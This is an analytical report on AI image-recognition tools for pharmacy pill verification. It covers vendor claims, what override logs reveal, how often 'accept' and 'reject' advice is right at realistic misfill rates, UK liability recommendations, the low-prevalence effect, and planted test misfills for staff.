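Eyecon's product manager says the feature can distinguish pills that look "nearly identical in size". The company gives no accuracy figure and cites no independent test to support this claim. To judge it, a pharmacy would need to know what share of misfills the software flags and how often it flags a correct fill. Similar size also isn't the hardest problem, since size is sometimes what distinguishes two pills of the same colour and shape.

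### Other products and their claims

Several companies sell image checks as part of larger machines. McKesson, a US drug distributor, offers PACVision for pharmacies that pack a patient's pills into pouches. It checks the number, colour, shape and size of the pills in each pouch. In August, ARxIUM (2026) announced a new version of its high-volume packaging machine with image-based verification. Capsa Healthcare (2026) includes "vision inspection" in its equipment for large central pharmacies, and says its technology fills more than 550,000 prescriptions a day. That figure doesn't measure how many wrong pills the inspection catches.

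The makers also describe the pharmacist's role differently. Eyecon's product manager says its feature "isn't a replacement for the pharmacist's judgment", while McKesson says PACVision frees staff to focus on care, "not manual checks". Pharmacists will probably expect to inspect the pills themselves if they hear the first message, but may feel entitled to skip the inspection if they hear the second. Researchers could easily test this by giving two groups the same software with different descriptions.

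Independent US pharmacies seem to talk more about other uses of AI than about image verification. The National Community Pharmacists Association's *Real-world, effective uses of AI* (2026) highlights a Nebraska pharmacy that reported saving over 2,700 staff hours in one month with a better phone system. Another of the pharmacy's tools helps coordinate refills and prepare packaging overnight. A pharmacist's experience of AI at work may therefore have little to do with recognising pills.

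### What barcode records can hide

Barcode scanning is the closest older technology to AI-assisted pill verification, and it shows why a complete electronic record can be misleading. NaphCare, which supplies medicines to US jails and prisons, says its pharmacists scan every package during verification. Even if a log showed that someone scanned a matching code each time, the contents of a package could still be wrong.

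Workarounds widen the gap. Suppose a technician needs three bottles of the same drug and scans one bottle three times because that is quicker. The log shows three correct scans, although nobody has checked the other two bottles. If one of them is a different strength, the scanner cannot detect the error. The technician may trust the scanner completely and still do this because she is pressed for time or confident that she picked the right bottles.

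Image verification closes some of these gaps because the camera photographs the pills themselves, but staff could work around it too. If a machine often flags pills with a worn imprint, staff might override the alert before looking at the tray, or count those pills by hand, which leaves no override in the log.

### What an override log reveals about trust

An override log counts the alerts that staff dismissed. In pill verification, a careful pharmacist should usually have a high override rate, because misfills are rare and most alerts are therefore false alarms. A high rate does not by itself show distrust or carelessness.

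Suppose a pharmacy uses the Michigan network on 10,000 bottles, of which 25 are misfills. This rate, 0.25%, is the lower of the error rates from US community pharmacies. The network misidentifies 1.54% of pills, so it would wrongly flag about 154 of the 9,975 correct fills. If it also flagged 20 of the 25 misfills and approved the other five, staff would see about 174 alerts, 89% of them wrong.

Three pharmacists could respond to those alerts as follows:

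| How the pharmacist responds | Correct fills released after an alert | Misfills released after an alert | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every flagged bottle correctly | 154 of 154 | 0 of 20 | 89% |
| Overrides 89% of alerts at random | 136 of 154 | 18 of 20 | 89% |
| Overrides every alert | 154 of 154 | 20 of 20 | 100% |

The first two pharmacists have the same override rate, but the second would send out 18 bottles of the wrong pills. The pharmacist who never looks at an alert has a rate only 11 percentage points higher than the perfect pharmacist's. A manager who tried to bring the rate down to 50% would be asking staff to reject dozens of good bottles.

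The five misfills that the AI approved don't appear in the override log, because there was no alert to override. They are among 9,826 unflagged bottles that staff would normally accept. For each of those bottles, the record is the same whether the pharmacist read the imprint and agreed with the AI or clicked without looking.

Drug interaction alerts, which warn that two of a patient's medicines may be unsafe together, are even harder to interpret. A pharmacist can reasonably dismiss one because the patient has taken both medicines for years or because the doctor has already adjusted the dose. Another pharmacist might dismiss the same alert out of habit. A reviewer needs to know about the patient to judge whether an override was right, and even then experts may disagree. There is usually a definite answer to whether a pill alert was correct, and a reviewer may need only the saved image to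 find it.

That makes pill verification a good place to study reliance in daily work. A second pharmacist could review the images from all 174 alerts without knowing what the first one decided. The pharmacy could then separate correct overrides from dangerous ones. To calculate a rate, it would also need the number of alerts that staff acted on.

Reviewing the unflagged bottles is much less efficient. With five misfills among 9,826, a random sample of 500 images would include a misfill only about a quarter of the time. Where pharmacists verify from pictures, the pharmacy could instead occasionally add a test image of a misfill, falsely marked as approved by the AI, and see who catches it. Staff would need to know about these tests, and knowing might make them more careful than usual.

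Changes in the log over time are also ambiguous. A pharmacist who overrides more alerts after a run of false alarms may have lost trust in the software. Alternatively, a software update or a new supplier's tablets may be causing more false alarms for her to override. Comparing pharmacists who work in the same pharmacy during the same weeks would help, because they see roughly the same mix of alerts.

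### Eight drug dispensers in Tanzania

People can differ a lot in how often they follow the same advice. Salim, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding how the use of AI decision support tools affect critical thinking*, studied eight dispensers in licensed drug shops in Tanzania. Patients often go to these shops first for help, so the dispensers do some diagnosis as well as selling medicines. They had worked with the research team for about a year on a wider trial of AI tools in their shops, but this study was a separate exercise on a tablet.

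Each dispenser read ten fictional cases and chose one of four possible diagnoses for each. The tablet then showed a different diagnosis, without reasons, and presented it as an AI's answer. There was no AI, and the software picked at random from the diagnoses she had not chosen. She could keep her answer, switch to the tablet's or choose another. A doctor then told her the "correct" answer, which the researchers had designed to make the supposed AI look right.

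The dispensers switched to the AI's answer in 20 of the 80 cases (25%). They kept their own answer in 55 and moved to a third option in five. One dispenser never followed the AI, while another followed it in seven cases out of ten. (The discussion gives her rate as 80%, but the table of individual answers shows 70%.)

Salim and colleagues consider 25% very high for random advice without an explanation. The figure looks less alarming given that the dispensers' own first answers were right only 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and that the feedback repeatedly marked the AI as right. Someone who believed the feedback would have had good reason to follow the AI almost every time. The researchers had expected some dispensers to start doing so, but none did. The researchers suggest that the dispensers may have wanted to prove themselves, or felt more confident about the later cases.

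The dispensers' ratings of the AI were much higher than their reliance on it. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its reliability at 4.5 on average. Only one set of whole-number answers from eight people fits the published mean and variance: five gave a 5, two gave a 4 and one gave a 3. So even the dispenser who never followed the AI rated its reliability at least 3.

Dispensers may differ less than the range from 0 to 70% suggests, because with only ten cases each, their rates would vary a good deal by chance. If every dispenser had the same 25% tendency to switch, there would be only about a 3% chance of seeing anyone switch seven times or more, so the most reliant dispenser probably was different. The other seven ranged from 0 to 40%, and chance could explain most of that variation. Without the most reliant dispenser, the average falls to 19%.

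The task was also very different from pill verification. The patients were fictional, so a dispenser couldn't examine them to check who was right, while a pharmacist can read the tablet. Several of the researchers worked for Elsa Health, which makes the AI tools in the wider trial, and the participants already knew the team. The study is useful mainly as a reason to look at individuals, because a pharmacy with a sensible-looking average override rate could still have one person who accepts nearly everything the software recommends.

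### Who makes the final check in the United States

In the United States, state law determines who may make the final check on a filled prescription. This person is normally a pharmacist, though some states let trained technicians check a colleague's work in certain settings. Image-recognition software can help with the check, but buying it doesn't by itself transfer the legal duty to the software.

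The software can save only limited time if a pharmacist still has to verify every bottle. If she checks as carefully as before, the AI adds a display for her to read. It saves her time only if she checks less closely, recognises pills faster with its help, or has fewer mistakes to send back because staff caught them during the count. Catching mistakes during the count is the safest of these, and Eyecon's early alerts could help staff do it.

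A technician who makes the final check may respond to the AI differently from a pharmacist. She might defer to it more if she has less training or feels less able to justify an override. But she might defer to it less if checking is her main task and she doesn't have to think about phone calls and drug interactions at the same time. The Michigan experiments tested only licensed pharmacists, so they can't show which effect is larger.

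### What the UK Commission said about responsibility

In the UK, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, had set it up a year earlier as an independent advisory body. The commission's central idea on responsibility is that manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators should have distinct duties.

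HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission wants contracts between makers and healthcare providers to set out who is responsible for which risk controls, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight" once a product is in use. *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, by the trade association techUK, summarises the underlying principle that nobody should be responsible for something they can't understand, control or act on.

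Under that principle, responsibility in pill verification depends on the error. If the AI approves a tablet whose imprint plainly doesn't match the reference image, the pharmacist can see the problem and stop the bottle, so it seems fair to hold her at least partly responsible. But she can't know that a recent software update made the AI worse at recognising white tablets unless the maker tells her. And if the pharmacy owner gives her five seconds per bottle, the owner, rather than the pharmacist, controls the risk from rushed checks.

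The Commission also warned that clinicians could become a "liability sink", taking the blame when AI goes wrong. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which represents doctors in legal claims, welcomed the warning but was disappointed that the report made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law. Without such an update, an injured patient may still bring a claim against the pharmacist even if a contract makes the maker responsible for the software.

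According to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*, between 77% and 88% of respondents in every group in the Commission's earlier call for evidence said the current legal framework was insufficient or had significant gaps. The 761 respondents chose to take part, so the figures may overstate concern among health professionals in general.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. It will set up a working group to clarify who is responsible for what, and expects to publish a fuller plan by spring 2027, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). The response makes no immediate legal changes, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), so UK pharmacists who use image checkers are still waiting for the clearer rules they were promised.

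Until then, the override log could add to her fear of blame, because it records every warning she dismisses. If she responds by rejecting bottles she believes are correct, her override rate will fall, and a manager could easily mistake the drop for growing trust.

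## What calibrated trust would change for patients

A pharmacist who trusts an AI more may also follow more of its wrong advice, so more trust isn't a goal in itself. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. A high rating on a trust slider isn't evidence that a pharmacist does either.

In pill verification, whether the AI advises "accept" or "reject" is the easiest clue to how likely it is to be right. In the first Michigan experiment, "accept" advice was right far more often than "reject" advice. A pharmacist who expected all the advice to be right 75% of the time would have trusted "accept" too little and "reject" too much.

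### How often each kind of advice is right

The share of "reject" advice that is right depends on how common misfills are as well as on the AI. If a is the AI's accuracy, assumed to be the same for misfills and right fills, and m is the share of bottles that are misfilled, then

share of "reject" advice that is right = a × m / [a × m + (1 − a) × (1 − m)]

| Setting | "Accept" advice that is right | "Reject" advice that is right |
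|---|---|---|
| First experiment (24% misfills) | 97% | 58% |
| AI 98.5% accurate, 1.5% misfills | 99.98% | 50% |
| AI 98.5% accurate, 0.25% misfills | 99.996% | 14% |

An AI in a pharmacy could be far more accurate than the one in the experiment and its red X would still be right less often than in the experiment, because misfills are so rare. Green boxes would be wrong about once in 4,300 bottles at the higher misfill rate.

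A red X that is right 14% of the time still deserves attention, because the chance that the bottle was misfilled was only 0.25% before the AI's advice. The red X has raised it more than fiftyfold. Even if the pharmacist couldn't look again, it would be better to reject the bottle if releasing a misfill is more than about six times as bad as rejecting a good bottle. In practice she can look again, and she should do so when she sees a red X, without concluding that the bottle is wrong or getting used to clicking past the warning because most of them are false.

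### Ten thousand bottles

Suppose 10,000 bottles reach the final check, 150 of them (1.5%) are misfills, and the AI is right 98.5% of the time on both kinds of bottle. It flags about 148 misfills and approves the other two. It also raises about 148 false alarms. If pharmacists respond to each kind of advice as they did in the first experiment, the number of misfills that leave the pharmacy is

150 × (0.985 × f + 0.015 × g)

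where f is the share of flagged misfills that pharmacists accept anyway, and g is the share they accept of the misfills that the AI approved. With the check plot, f was 8.2% and g was 23.3%, which gives 12.6 misfills. The same method gives the other results:

| | Misfills that leave the pharmacy | Right fills needlessly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28 | 532 |
| Check plot | 13 | 105 |
| Check plot and uncertainty plot | 6 | 593 |
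| AI always obeyed | 2 | 148 |

Nearly all the misfills that pharmacists let through when using an AI are ones the AI had flagged. These make up 12.1 of the 12.6 misfills per 10,000 bottles with the check plot, and 5.8 of the 6.1 with the uncertainty plot. Under-reliance therefore lets through far more misfills than over-reliance, which accounts for about half a bottle in 10,000. When an AI is accurate, pharmacists have many more chances to overrule good advice than to follow bad advice.

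Experiments on other tasks have found a similar imbalance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to fix one. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct answer and replaced their own correct answer with a wrong one 1.7% of the time.

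"Under-reliance" may be a slightly unfair name for what the pharmacists did. Some of them probably took the red X seriously, compared the two pictures and saw no difference. More trust would have helped only if it had led them to do something else, such as tip the pills out and read the imprint.

The uncertainty plot stops six or seven more misfills than the check plot alone, but it causes almost 490 more needless rejections, or about 75 for each extra misfill stopped. If each rejection took three minutes to sort out, the extra ones would take 24 hours. Always following the AI would stop more misfills than the uncertainty plot and cause fewer needless rejections. Compared with the check plot, it would release ten fewer misfills and cause about 40 more needless rejections. Taken at face value, the example supports letting the AI decide.

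### Why the example could be wrong

The response rates come from a task in which almost a quarter of the bottles were misfilled. This may have made participants more inclined to reject bottles, and without AI they rejected 532 good ones. At that rate, an average US community pharmacy, with 1,215 prescriptions a week, would send back about 65 good bottles a week. Working pharmacists probably reject far fewer, but if they are less inclined to reject bottles, they will also let more misfills through.

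People overlook more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory study in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of trials, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons of searches for rare and common targets from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one, an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. The shift wasn't reliably smaller for professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, than for novices. The average may be too large, because smaller studies reported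 bigger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

A rough calculation shows how such a shift could change the example. Suppose pharmacists without AI can tell misfills from correct fills as well as they did in the experiment (a d′ of about 2.5), but become so cautious about rejecting bottles that they send back only 1% of the correct fills. They would then catch about 57% of the misfills, and 65 misfills would leave the pharmacy instead of 28. Needless rejections would fall from 532 to 99.

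Real mammograms show a change in the same direction. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares how radiologists judged the same 758 examinations in routine screening and in a study where half of the examinations showed cancer. In the study, the radiologists found more of the cancers (81%, up from 61% in routine screening) but correctly cleared fewer of the healthy women (67%, down from 98%). The rarity of cancer in routine screening isn't the only possible reason, since a reading in a study has no consequences for a patient.

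Pill verification may be less vulnerable than these tasks because the pharmacist compares two pictures instead of searching a cluttered one. Caruso and colleagues describe a similar task, matching unfamiliar faces, in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each decision whether they were right. Pharmacists rarely get that feedback at work.

If pharmacists do overlook misfills because they are rare, the example could understate the AI's benefit. Half of the roughly 300 bottles the AI flags are misfills, so misfills are not rare among them. If pharmacists responded to those bottles as they did in the experiment, but caught none of the misfills the AI approved, about 14 misfills would leave the pharmacy, compared with 65 without AI. At a misfill rate of 0.25%, however, six out of seven warnings would be false, and pharmacists might well begin to dismiss them.

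The 1.5% rate is doubtful because it mainly describes errors that got past the final check, and the example should use the share of bottles that are wrong before that check. If the rate were 0.25%, all the misfill figures would fall to a sixth of their current values, and the number of needless rejections would barely change.

The most fragile assumption is that the AI catches 98.5% of misfills. The AI mostly confuses pills that look alike, and it will catch fewer misfills if staff confuse the same pills. The next table keeps everything else the same but lowers the share of misfills that the AI flags to 80%:

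| Share of misfills the AI flags | No AI | Check plot | Check plot and uncertainty plot | AI always obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 28 | 13 | 6 | 2 |
| 80% | 28 | 17 | 10 | 30 |

Always obeying the AI is now slightly worse than having no AI. Over-reliance also becomes a problem, because the AI had approved seven of the 17 misfills released with the check plot. By this calculation, always obeying the AI is better than checking with the check plot only if the AI flags more than about 90% of misfills.

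The results with 80% may still be too favourable, because they're calculated with pharmacists catching 77% of the misfills the AI approves, a rate based on 30 decisions about two bottles. If those pills also look alike to people and pharmacists catch only half, 25 misfills would leave the pharmacy with the check plot, although the figure without AI would rise too. The AI's approval could also make a shared mistake harder to correct. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, when one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, teams missed more of their chances to adopt a correct one, with the share rising to 64.5%.

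Drugs outside the network's 352 codes would cause a different problem. The network's answer could never match the prescription, so it would reject every correct fill. If 5% of the 10,000 bottles were for such drugs, there would be about 490 extra false alarms, and only 19% of "reject" advice would be correct, down from 50%. The obvious remedy is for the software to give no advice on these drugs.

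### Clearer displays of uncertainty

The uncertainty plot shows how certain the AI's identification of a pill is, but the pharmacist needs to know how likely the pill is to be the prescribed one. The two can differ a lot. If the AI gave one drug an average probability of 0.50, a second drug 0.45 and the prescribed drug 0.01, the histogram for its prediction would show uncertainty. But that uncertainty would only be about which wrong pill is in the bottle, because the AI has almost ruled out the prescribed drug.

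This could explain some of the wide histograms that appeared with correct rejections in the first experiment and seem to have lowered trust in the AI. A display could instead show the average probability that the pill is the prescribed drug, in words or as a single bar. The 2021 network's probabilities were too low, so the developers would first have to correct them, and also adjust them for how rare misfills are in the pharmacy. Lester and colleagues call for research on uncertainty displays that are easier to interpret, but the Michigan experiments did not test this one.

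More information about an AI's advice doesn't necessarily help people recognise when the advice is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested explanations and a breakdown of the advice by type of input. When people had both, appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. All of the detectable improvement came from people following correct advice more often, and they became no better at overriding the AI when it was wrong.

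The pharmacists' request for a picture of the look-alike pill has some indirect support. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw the AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which could easily have been chance, and 61% of people still adopted its suggestion. Comparing two pictures of tablets with a photograph may be easier than judging two answers, but the weak result when the AI was wrong is a reason to test the idea on misfills that the AI approves.

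### Interrupting only when the AI is confident

Wrong interruptions greatly reduced trust in the AI in the timing experiment, and Kim and colleagues suggest showing alerts only when the AI's confidence is high. German breast screening has used such a system on a large scale. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used the AI. The AI tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal. For the most suspicious ones, it showed a "safety net" alert only if the radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious.

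The safety net appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted its suggestion in about half of these cases (1,077), which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, so at least 9% of the alerts were right. Among the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal, radiologists found only 20 cancers, or one in about 7,700. As in pill verification, the AI's warnings were worth having even though most were false, and its reassurance was almost always right.

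Screening with the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and no more women were called back for further tests. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one, although Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for differences between the groups. The comparison also covers the whole system, including the normal tags, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the confidence threshold.

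Setting a threshold on the current histogram could do harm in a pharmacy. Most correct rejections in the first experiment came with a wide histogram, so a rule that hid warnings when the AI seemed unsure might have hidden most of the useful ones. A threshold on the probability of the prescribed drug would make more sense, though it wouldn't help with wrong pills that the AI confidently accepts.

Pharmacists may also respond differently to an AI that sometimes withholds advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of personal finance decisions, with AI advice on either all of them or only some. People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice when the AI was selective, apparently because they had less of it to weigh against their own judgement, while people who did not consider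 themselves knowledgeable tended to accept less.

Pharmacists probably consider themselves experts at recognising pills, so a selective AI might reduce their under-reliance. But all the advice in that experiment was sound, so it couldn't show whether its participants would also have accepted more bad advice.

A pharmacist who is confident in her first decision may not change it, even after a well-chosen alert. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching, after adjusting for whether the AI was right. The analysis was exploratory and included only 27 people. If the finding holds for pharmacists, an alert that names the feature to recheck may work better than one that only indicates a disagreement.

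### Planted test misfills

If pharmacists miss misfills because they rarely see them, showing them more misfills should help. Airports already do something similar with security screeners, projecting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and telling the screener afterwards that it was a test.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the method on students searching for letters among similar shapes. In an eye-tracking experiment, planted targets raised the share of real targets that 32 students found from 68.0% to 75.6%, without significantly increasing false alarms. Their eye movements suggest they became quicker to look at shapes resembling the planted targets.

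For the same reason, the benefit didn't carry over to targets that looked different. When all the planted targets were the same letter, the students got no better at finding the other letter. A pharmacy would therefore have to plant the kinds of misfill it most needs to catch, such as the right tablet in the wrong strength. Planting an obviously wrong capsule would be easier but would probably help little.

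Other studies are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier project that tried seven ways to reduce misses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Double screening is a demanding comparison, though, and a pharmacy that can't afford a second pharmacist might prefer test cases to a single check.

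Planting enough tests would be difficult in practice. Becker and colleagues' first experiment planted 50 targets among 250 real trials. At that ratio, the average community pharmacy would need more than 240 test bottles a week, and nobody has shown that two or three would be enough. Planted tests could still measure how well staff detect errors. Beex-Oosterhuis, de Vogel and colleagues (2013) used fictitious patients for a similar purpose in *Detection and correct handling of prescribing errors in Dutch hospital pharmacies*, although the errors were in prescriptions.

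Tests in which the AI appears to approve a misfill could also distort trust. An average pharmacy takes about eight weeks to fill the 10,000 bottles in the example, and the AI approves a real misfill roughly once a month. One planted false approval a week would make such errors seem nearly five times as common as they are. This distortion might be acceptable if the tests keep pharmacists looking at the pills, but staff should know how many of the errors were planted.

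### Feedback and training

Telling pharmacists the outcome after every bottle to calibrate their trust could make them more likely to miss rare errors. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards overlooking rare targets in studies that gave feedback after every trial. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn not to expect a target. Summaries after a block of trials had no reliable effect, but all the evidence on summaries came from one publication.

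Feedback about flagged bottles would have less of this problem, because misfills are much more common among them. After a recheck, the software could record whether the red X was right and show the pharmacist the running total for that drug. She might learn that warnings about one white tablet are nearly always false, while those about a certain pair of strengths are right half the time. The pharmacy would need to confirm each result independently, since she could override an alert that was right.

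Lester and colleagues draw a similar lesson from interviews with pathologists, who learn their colleagues' strengths and weaknesses and wanted to know an AI's in the same way. Training for pill recognition could cover the drug pairs the AI confuses most, the drugs it doesn't know, and how often each kind of advice is right at realistic misfill rates. The 15-minute tutorial in the first experiment explained the displays, but some pharmacists still seem to have had trouble with the histogram.

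Training might also work better if the AI left the decision to the pharmacist. Lester and colleagues cite an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which all three kinds of AI help improved people's decisions, but people learned only when they saw an explanation without a recommendation. In a pharmacy, the screen could show that the AI reads the imprint as N4 and leave the pharmacist to notice that the prescribed tablet is marked N3.
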